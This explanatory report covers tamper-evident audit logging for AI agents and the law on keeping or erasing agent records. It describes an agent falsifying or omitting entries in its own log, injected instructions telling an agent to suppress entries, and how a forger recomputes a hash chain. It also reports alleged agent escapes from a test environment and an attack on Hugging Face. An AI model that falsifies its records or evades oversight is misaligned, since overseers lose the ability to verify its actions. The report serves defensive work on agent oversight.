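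These rules assume that the audit trail itself is safe. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue widely used in US government, includes a control, AU-9, that protects audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion. Open Security Architecture, which reproduces the control, shows that systems needing the highest protection must also store their audit records on a physically different system and protect them cryptographically. Write-once storage and two-person approval for deletions are optional. *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information* gives NIST's reason for limiting who manages a log: people with special access who are themselves under audit could block the logging or alter the records.

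Guidance written for AI agents is newer and less settled. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends giving every entry the same named fields, including the time, agent, type of operation, reason for the decision and outcome. It also warns against logging only errors, since investigators then can't reconstruct the full sequence of events.

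The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a related draft. Its working group adopted a version by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and has since replaced it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the new draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but that its minimum fields omit details such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing an investigator where an agent had sent a customer's address. Zhao also lists two formal standards for AI logging, one international and one European, that were close to completion in September 2026.

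### Linking entries with hashes

To make a log tamper-evident, designers usually start with a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short, fixed-length code called a *hash*. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

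In a *hash chain*, each hash covers the previous hash and the new entry:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ∥ *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is entry number *n*, H is the hash function, and ∥ joins two pieces of text end to end. The first entry has nothing before it, so *h*₀ can be a row of zeros. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the latest hash depends on every entry and on their order.

Suppose the company's audit log has four entries about the Meyers. The hashes here are invented and cut to four characters.

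| Entry | Text | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:58 Engineer starts the agent | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:00 Agent merges the two Meyers | 42b9 |
| 3 | 10:20 Colleague opens the Meyer record | e05d |
| 4 | 11:00 Engineer separates the two Meyers | 91fa |

Someone who wants to protect the agent's reputation changes "Agent" in entry 2 to "Colleague". To check the log, an auditor recalculates each entry's hash from its text and the previous entry's stored hash. The forger can fix each mismatch by replacing one more hash.

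| What the forger has changed | Stored hashes 2, 3 and 4 | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| The text of entry 2 | 42b9, e05d, 91fa | Hash 2 should be d833 |
| The text and hash 2 | d833, e05d, 91fa | Hash 3 should be 6a17 |
| The text and hashes 2 and 3 | d833, 6a17, 91fa | Hash 4 should be 0cf4 |
| The text and hashes 2, 3 and 4 | d833, 6a17, 0cf4 | Everything matches |

In the last row, the forger has recomputed the rest of the chain, so nothing in the log reveals the change. A longer log offers little protection, because computers calculate hashes quickly. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype log for agents that took about 48 millionths of a second to process an entry with a hash chain. At that speed, a forger could redo a million entries in under a minute.

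### A copy of the latest hash

The defence is to give the latest hash to somebody the forger does not control. If the company emails 91fa to its outside auditor at 11:05, she can later see that the altered log ends in 0cf4 instead. She can hold the hash without seeing any customer's data. But she can't recover the original text from the hash, so the company also needs a backup of the log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what the outside copy adds to a chain in which each entry holds the hash of the one before it. They edited or deleted entries at ten places in a log of 10,000. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. Both times it missed the change to the last entry, because no later entry held that entry's hash. The chain alone also failed whenever a forger kept two internally consistent versions of the log to show to different people. Comparing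 those versions with hashes published elsewhere exposed the forgery in all ten tests.

The outside copy protects only the entries that were in the log when the copy was made. If an agent takes one action per second and the company publishes a hash every 100 actions, a forger has up to 100 seconds to change a new entry undetected. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that publishing this often would cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a low-cost blockchain network, compared with $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. Publishing every 1,000 actions would cut the cost on the cheaper network to 23 cents but give a forger up to about 17 minutes.

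Most companies probably don't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that two organisations with an agreed auditor may do better with a timestamping service. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on whom to trust.

### Proving one entry among a million

With a plain chain, an auditor who wants to check entry 2 against the latest hash also needs every later entry. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. Software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains, called the *root*. For four entries:

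root = H( H( H(*e*₁) ∥ H(*e*₂) ) ∥ H( H(*e*₃) ∥ H(*e*₄) ) )

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry and two hashes, H(*e*₁) and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. She hashes entry 2, joins the result to H(*e*₁) and hashes the pair, then joins that to the other hash and hashes once more. If the result matches the root she already holds, the entry is in the log.

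Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for an entry in a log of a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The company could use this proof to show the Leeds customer that the log contains the merge of her record, without handing over everyone else's entries.

The two methods can also be combined. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the system arranges each batch of entries in a tree and chains the roots. If M*ₜ* is the root of batch *t*, the system publishes R*ₜ* = H(M*ₜ* ∥ R*ₜ₋₁*). A missing batch breaks the chain of roots, just as a missing entry breaks an ordinary chain.

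Certificate Transparency is the most familiar large system of this kind. Browsers rely on certificates that are meant to prove a website's identity, but the organisations that issue them sometimes give one to the wrong party. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public append-only logs, which *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cites as a model for agents' records. When an organisation revokes a bad certificate, the entry stays in the log, where the site's real owner can find it.

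*NovaFabric* (2026), another design for agents' logs, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps. Later researchers adapted it for logs on computers that an attacker might take over, and added short proofs that a newer log still contains an older one unchanged. The cryptography is therefore well established, but its use for agents remains fairly untested.

Certificate Transparency also gives certificate issuers a reason to use the log, because major browsers such as Chrome and Safari generally reject a certificate that comes without proof of logging. Agents' logs usually lack such a check, and an agent's action normally works just as well if nobody logs it.

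### Removing the text and keeping its place

If the 10:00 entry in a hash chain contains the two women's addresses, deleting them changes the entry's hash and breaks the link to the next entry. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, deals with this by replacing the deleted entry with a removal notice. The notice keeps the entry's identifier, time and link to the previous entry, and adds the date and reason for the deletion. It also stores the entry's old hash, so that software can still check the next link without the deleted text.

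The notice shows where an entry used to be, but not whether the stated reason is true. In Sharif's design, someone could also change the stated reason later without breaking the chain, because the next entry's hash covers the original text and not the notice. The company can close this gap by also recording the removal as a new entry at the end of the log.

The old hash lets anyone who kept a copy of the deleted entry show that the copy is genuine, but it also lets people test guesses about what the entry said. Suppose everything in the entry is predictable except the Leeds customer's address. Britain has roughly 30 million addresses, and an ordinary computer can try each one in the entry, hash the result and find the match within minutes. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse a similar optional "fingerprint" of the full content to recover the data. That is reasonable for a long transcript,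 but a short entry with one unknown detail is much less safe.

A *salt* prevents this guessing. It is a long random value that software adds to the text before hashing and stores outside the log. The log entry holds only H(salt ∥ text), and the text sits in a separate store, so deleting the text leaves the entry unchanged and breaks no links. If the company keeps the salt, it can still check a customer's copy of the text against the entry. If it destroys the salt too, no one can confirm a correct guess or a genuine copy.

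PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* reports that the EU's privacy regulators now generally consider unsalted hashes insufficient to keep data confidential on a public blockchain. Their final guidelines also treat the hash as personal data, so a log of hashed personal data is still subject to privacy law.

The company can instead store the text encrypted and destroy the key when it wants the text gone. This is useful if the text has reached many backups, because nobody has to find them all. It fails if someone has kept the key or an unencrypted copy. According to PPC Land, the regulators also warn that the erasure lasts only until someone breaks the encryption.

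Key destruction can also fail because of how the system makes its keys. *Agent Flight Recorder* derives a key for each batch from one master secret, and a key for each entry from the batch key. This lets a company give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. But anyone with the batch key can recreate a deleted entry key, so Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the company has to destroy or replace the batch key material too. An independent random key for each entry would make single deletions easier, but the company would have to store many more keys. Their log also keeps a hash of the unencrypted content, and they describe no salt for it, so a person could still guess the content and check the guess against the hash after the key is destroyed.

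| What the company keeps | What it still proves | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A removal notice alone | That the log has a marked gap, with the reason somebody gave | The time and type of the removed entry |
| A notice and an unsalted hash | Also whether a surviving copy is genuine | Also the text, if someone can guess it |
| A notice, a salted hash and the salt | The same, for anyone who receives the salt | The text, if someone with the salt can guess it |
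| A notice and a salted hash, with the salt destroyed | That the entry keeps its place in the chain | The time and type of the entry |
| Encrypted text, with the key destroyed | That the encrypted text has not changed, if the log has its hash | Its approximate length, and the text if the encryption fails |

For the Meyers, a salted hash would work well if the outside auditor held the salt. The company would no longer have the addresses in its log, and the Leeds customer could still prove what the company had sent if she got a copy of the email.

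### False entries in a perfect chain

Hash chains and Merkle trees can detect later changes to a log entry, but they can't show that the entry was true or that the log includes every action.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the records written by the scaffolding of aider, a coding agent, then made the scaffolding write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

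Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. Another coding agent, SWE-agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends more than one, the scaffolding rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found gaps from rejected replies in 19 of 28 runs with one model, though each record looked complete.

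Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether anyone had tampered with them. The model with the fewest false alarms flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. People, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

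Keeping a second record worked far better. The researchers kept their own log of the traffic between the scaffolding and the model, outside the scaffolding's control, and compared it with the agent's record in both directions. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

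Zhao gives a short proof that a second record, or something equally independent, is necessary. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent to outsiders in March, and the agent's log shows two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so no method of checking that log alone can confirm the claim, no matter what hashes and signatures protect it.

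Disproving the claim takes less evidence than proving it. If the mail server's log shows that the agent sent an email, and a complete log of approvals shows no approval for it, the claim is false even if many other records are missing. In another of Zhao's examples, the approvals log for the relevant hour has been lost. Zhao would call the email's status undecidable, because an approval may have existed, and would report the lost log as a separate failure.

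A second record is useful only if whoever might falsify the first cannot also change the second. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that when a company runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the company. The customer database's own log is a good check on the merging agent but a weaker one on the company. The copy of the quote in the Hull customer's inbox is better evidence for checking the company.

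### Keeping the agent away from its own log

An agent that can write to its own log can hide its mistakes. *When the AI lies to its own logs* warns that an attacker could also plant instructions in text the agent reads, telling it to suppress or falsify entries. An append-only rule would stop the agent from deleting entries but not from adding false ones, such as those that investigators found in the Hugging Face transcripts.

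A safer design sends every tool call through a *gateway*, a separate program that writes the log entry and then passes the call on. The agent never receives a password for the log. Sharif recommends this for agents above the lowest levels of trust, and suggests that the gateway sign its entries with a key the agent does not have.

For high-risk systems, Sharif also requires one entry before any action that changes something outside the agent and another with the result. An entry made afterwards cannot show that a permission check came before the action. The earlier entry also survives if the action crashes the system before the agent can report the result.

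A gateway cannot log actions that bypass it. The PocketOS agent, for example, sent its deletion request straight to Railway, so a gateway that covered only the company's approved database tools would not have logged it. Companies therefore have to block the other routes or compare the gateway's log with records from the services the agent can reach. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that special hardware could one day prove to outsiders that a gateway ran unmodified software, but they have not built this.

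### The cost of storage, and the secrets in it

The protection takes little space. Entries in *Agent Flight Recorder* averaged 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log, so 100,000 actions would fill about 51 megabytes. Full transcripts take more. AWS suggests keeping detailed debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and audit logs for one to seven years. If a company keeps its transcripts only as long as its debugging logs and finds the Meyer merge a month later, it will still know what the agent did, but it may never learn why because the transcripts will have been deleted.

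Designers disagree about whether the protected log should include the agent's reasoning. AWS lists the reason for a decision among the standard fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because of privacy, intellectual property and some model providers' terms. Sharif stores only a hash of the reasoning and requires any raw data to go in a separate system. An investigator can use the hash to verify a copy of the reasoning, but only if somebody has kept one.

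Transcripts can also contain secrets. An agent that opens a settings file may copy a password into its transcript, and one that searches for duplicate customers will copy their addresses. AWS advises removing personal information before an entry is stored, and calls this the only reliable place to do it. The advice matters more for a log that nobody can edit. AWS also recommends a storage setting that stops even the account's owner from deleting an entry until a fixed period ends, so private information logged by mistake could stay there for years.

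But removing too much destroys evidence. To find out why the agent merged the Meyers, the engineer needs to know whether it received two different addresses. She can't tell if the software replaces both with the word "address", but replacing them with "address 1" and "address 2" would show her that they differed without revealing where either woman lives.

If a password gets into the log anyway, the company can cancel the password, which makes the logged copy useless. That doesn't work for a customer's address, so before the agent starts work, the company has to decide how to keep addresses out of the log.

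## When does the law require records to be kept, and when deleted?

European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, while American courts can punish a company for deleting evidence. A company with customers on both continents may have to satisfy both. In 2025, for example, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that its users had deleted.

### Europe's logging rules

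The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs from *high-risk* systems. The Act defines these mainly by their use, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets essential services, but also covers AI in some products that already need safety approval. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can spot dangerous situations and monitor how the systems work in practice. The article lists what an entry must contain only for some biometric systems.

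Article 19 requires the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep these logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 26 places the same duty on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep only the logs it controls. Other EU or national law, especially on personal data, takes precedence over both articles.

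Nobody has to comply with these three articles yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, a few days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Even then, the rules would probably not apply to an agent that merges duplicate customer records, because that is not a high-risk use.

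Article 73 covers *serious incidents*, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident and investigate it. It must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the AI system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

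This limit protects the AI system but not the record it damaged, so an engineer could still revert a bad entry immediately. Clearing the agent's memory or retraining its model to see whether the error goes away is riskier, because outside investigators could no longer examine the agent that made the mistake. The provider must tell the authorities before making such changes, but the article doesn't require it to wait for their permission.

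It is less clear when Article 73 takes practical effect. The law firm Steptoe points out that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates, which suggests that the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the main rules for those begin in December 2027 at the earliest, so probably no one has to report under it yet. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to document and report serious incidents under Article 55.

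### Reporting rules in two American states

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of *frontier models* to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier models are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls must do so outside a test designed to provoke the behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

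SB 53 also has a sensible rule on redaction. A developer may black out parts of the safety documents it has to publish, for example to protect trade secrets. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The table compares these rules with the personal data breach rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

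| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days, cut to 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure | Probably no practical effect yet |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident with a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident with a frontier model | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
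| GDPR, Article 33 | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours | In force |

Only the GDPR's rule, which British law also has, would cover an error as ordinary as the Meyer merge. The AI laws are aimed at disasters, so regulators will learn little from them about how often agents make everyday mistakes.

### Once a lawsuit is likely

American law has no general rule that companies must keep their agents' logs. The duty to keep evidence begins when a company reasonably expects a lawsuit. The company must then suspend the routine deletion of relevant records, which lawyers call a *litigation hold*. If transcripts are deleted after 30 days and a customer's lawyer threatens to sue on day 10, the company has 20 days to stop the deletion.

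Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a company loses electronic records it should have kept, because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the records cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order only what is needed to cure that harm. Harsher sanctions require a finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the information. The judge may then tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it.

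Suppose an engineer at an American company restores a backup and wipes out an hour of version history. The rule probably doesn't apply if she does this minutes after finding an error, before anyone has complained or has much reason to. But if she does it a week later, after the lawyer's letter has arrived, the company may face sanctions even if she only wanted to tidy up. The harshest sanctions would depend on whether she meant to get rid of the evidence. The company could avoid sanctions if a customer still had a copy in their inbox, because the lost information could then be replaced.

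Destroying records can also be a crime. Under section 1519 of Title 18 of the US Code, a person who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. The section also covers acts in contemplation of an investigation that has not begun. An AI agent that falsifies its own log can't be prosecuted, so a prosecutor would presumably have to prove what somebody at the company knew and intended.

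### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings the case under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

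Records matter throughout these allegations. The state says OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. It also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company lawyer could fairly conclude that a clear list of failures would help the other side.

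But California also faults OpenAI for not handing over records. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. A court has yet to test these allegations. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI".

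OpenAI had reason to expect litigation, and therefore to keep the transcripts of those runs, probably from July and at the latest from when the subpoenas arrived. The case is in a state court, so California's rules on lost evidence apply instead of Rule 37(e). California also makes it a misdemeanour to wilfully destroy a record to keep it out of a trial or an authorised investigation. The research model that OpenAI encrypted after the attack may still be available as evidence if the company has kept the key.

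### The European right to erasure

By contrast, Article 5 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. Keeping old transcripts in case they prove useful one day is unlikely to qualify. Article 17 lets a person have her data erased without undue delay if, for example, the organisation no longer needs it or processed it unlawfully.

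Article 17 also has exceptions. An organisation may keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation, but only one under EU or member state law, so an American court order doesn't count. It may also keep data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. This second exception is more promising for a company that an American court has ordered to keep data that a European customer wants erased.

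Under Article 18, a person can ask an organisation to *restrict* her data instead of erasing it. The organisation then stores the data but can do almost nothing else with it unless she agrees or a legal claim requires it. She can choose this if the organisation processed the data unlawfully, or if it no longer needs the data but she needs it for a legal claim.

The GDPR requires a record of some mistakes. Under Article 33, organisations must document every breach of personal data, including its effects and what they did about it, so that a regulator can check whether they complied. The record doesn't have to repeat the leaked data.

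White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that the European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendments had passed. So at the end of 2026, Europe's limits on keeping personal data apply in full, but its main rules on keeping AI logs do not.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduced some of them for users. Users' stored conversations, or *output logs*, could show how often ChatGPT did this. But OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days of a user deleting it.

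In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still had not committed to doing so. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required it to keep and store separately all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

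OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it already kept tens of billions of conversations. She refused in a second *Order* (2025), repeating a hypothetical she had put to the company in January, in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete his chats. If such users delete their chats more often than others do, the surviving logs will understate the copying, much as uneven deletion made the worse of two agents look better.

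According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most businesses that built products on OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or businesses with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. If a company ran an agent on OpenAI's models that summer and expected its data to be deleted after 30 days, OpenAI might instead have been holding it indefinitely. OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

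OpenAI (2025) objected in June that people trust ChatGPT with their illnesses, finances and relationships, that the plaintiffs had no evidence that deleted chats contained more news articles than other chats, and that full compliance would take months of engineering. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the challenge on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

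OpenAI's objection about proportion had some merit, since the order required it to keep everyone's deleted chats because of what a few people might have done. But OpenAI was also defending deletions that could have removed evidence against it. Comparing deleted chats with retained ones would have helped the judges more than an inference. The court did order a sampling exercise, but the public version of the plaintiffs' later motion omits the results.

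The two sides eventually agreed to end the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from keeping newly deleted data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, wherever the users were.

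In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise businesses to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. If OpenAI had been able to do this from the start, it might have negotiated the European exception in May. The orders did not affect businesses whose data OpenAI never stored. Ryan Kriger, a university lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, said that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data in the first place.

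The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Wang called OpenAI's first version, which contained over 19 billion redactions, unusable. In March she ordered the company to hand over another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported.

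In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order, and that it had to replace more than a million of the 20 million sampled conversations because the originals were gone. They want the judge to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that it deleted billions of logs. Under Rule 37(e), the judge could instruct the jury to presume that those logs were unfavourable to OpenAI only after a finding that OpenAI meant to deprive the plaintiffs of evidence. OpenAI replied in August that the news outlets were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that in early November the court had still not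 ruled on whether the training was lawful.

### A diagnosis in a delivery ticket

Suppose an Irish furniture company uses an agent to handle delivery requests. On Monday morning a customer, Maeve Doyle, emails to ask for a later date because she has chemotherapy on Thursday. The agent pastes her whole email into a shared ticket that 45 employees and an outside courier firm can read. An employee notices the mistake at 11:00 on Wednesday. By then 12 colleagues have opened the ticket, and the courier has received a copy by email.

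The courier needed only the new date. Health data has extra protection under the GDPR, and the company had no good reason to show it to all these people, so it has to remove the details whether or not Doyle asks. It also has to remove them from the ticket's history, the search index and any memory the agent consults, so a revert would not be enough. The company should ask the courier to delete its copy too.

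Before removing anything, the company should copy the ticket and the agent's transcript to a place that only its lawyer or privacy officer can open. It needs the copies to find out why the agent pasted the whole email, and may need them if Doyle sues. Once an engineer has found the cause, she can work from a transcript with the diagnosis removed.

The company probably has to report the breach to Ireland's data protection regulator by 11:00 on Saturday, because an outside firm received health data. If the risk to Doyle is high, the company must also tell her. It should tell her even if the risk is lower, since she may have a view on what happens to the evidence.

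| Material | Who may see it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis in the ticket, its history, the search index and the agent's memory | Nobody | Remove it as soon as the sealed copy exists |
| The courier's copy | Nobody | The courier deletes it and confirms this |
| The new delivery date | Support staff and the courier | As long as other order details |
| A notice in the ticket that someone removed personal data, with the date and a neutral reason | Everyone who uses the ticket | As long as the ticket |
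| The breach record, without the diagnosis | The privacy officer and the regulator | No fixed period; long enough for the regulator to check it |
| The sealed ticket and transcript | The lawyer or privacy officer | Until the investigation ends and any claim is settled or out of time |
| The log of who opened the ticket | Security staff and the privacy officer | The usual period, or longer if there is a claim |

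The time limit for suing depends on national law and can run to several years, but that doesn't justify keeping every leaked message for that long. If Doyle asks the company to erase the sealed copy, it can refuse only if it needs the copy for a legal claim or for another reason the GDPR accepts, and it normally has a month to explain why. If she is thinking of suing, she can instead ask the company to keep the copy under restriction. She would not have that option if the company had purged everything on Wednesday to protect her privacy.

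If Doyle were American and her lawyer threatened to sue in a federal court, the company would have to stop the deletion timers on the sealed copy, the transcript and the access log. It could still remove her diagnosis from the shared ticket, because a duty to preserve evidence doesn't require the company to keep it visible there. The clerk's office did much the same with the two judges' withdrawn rulings.
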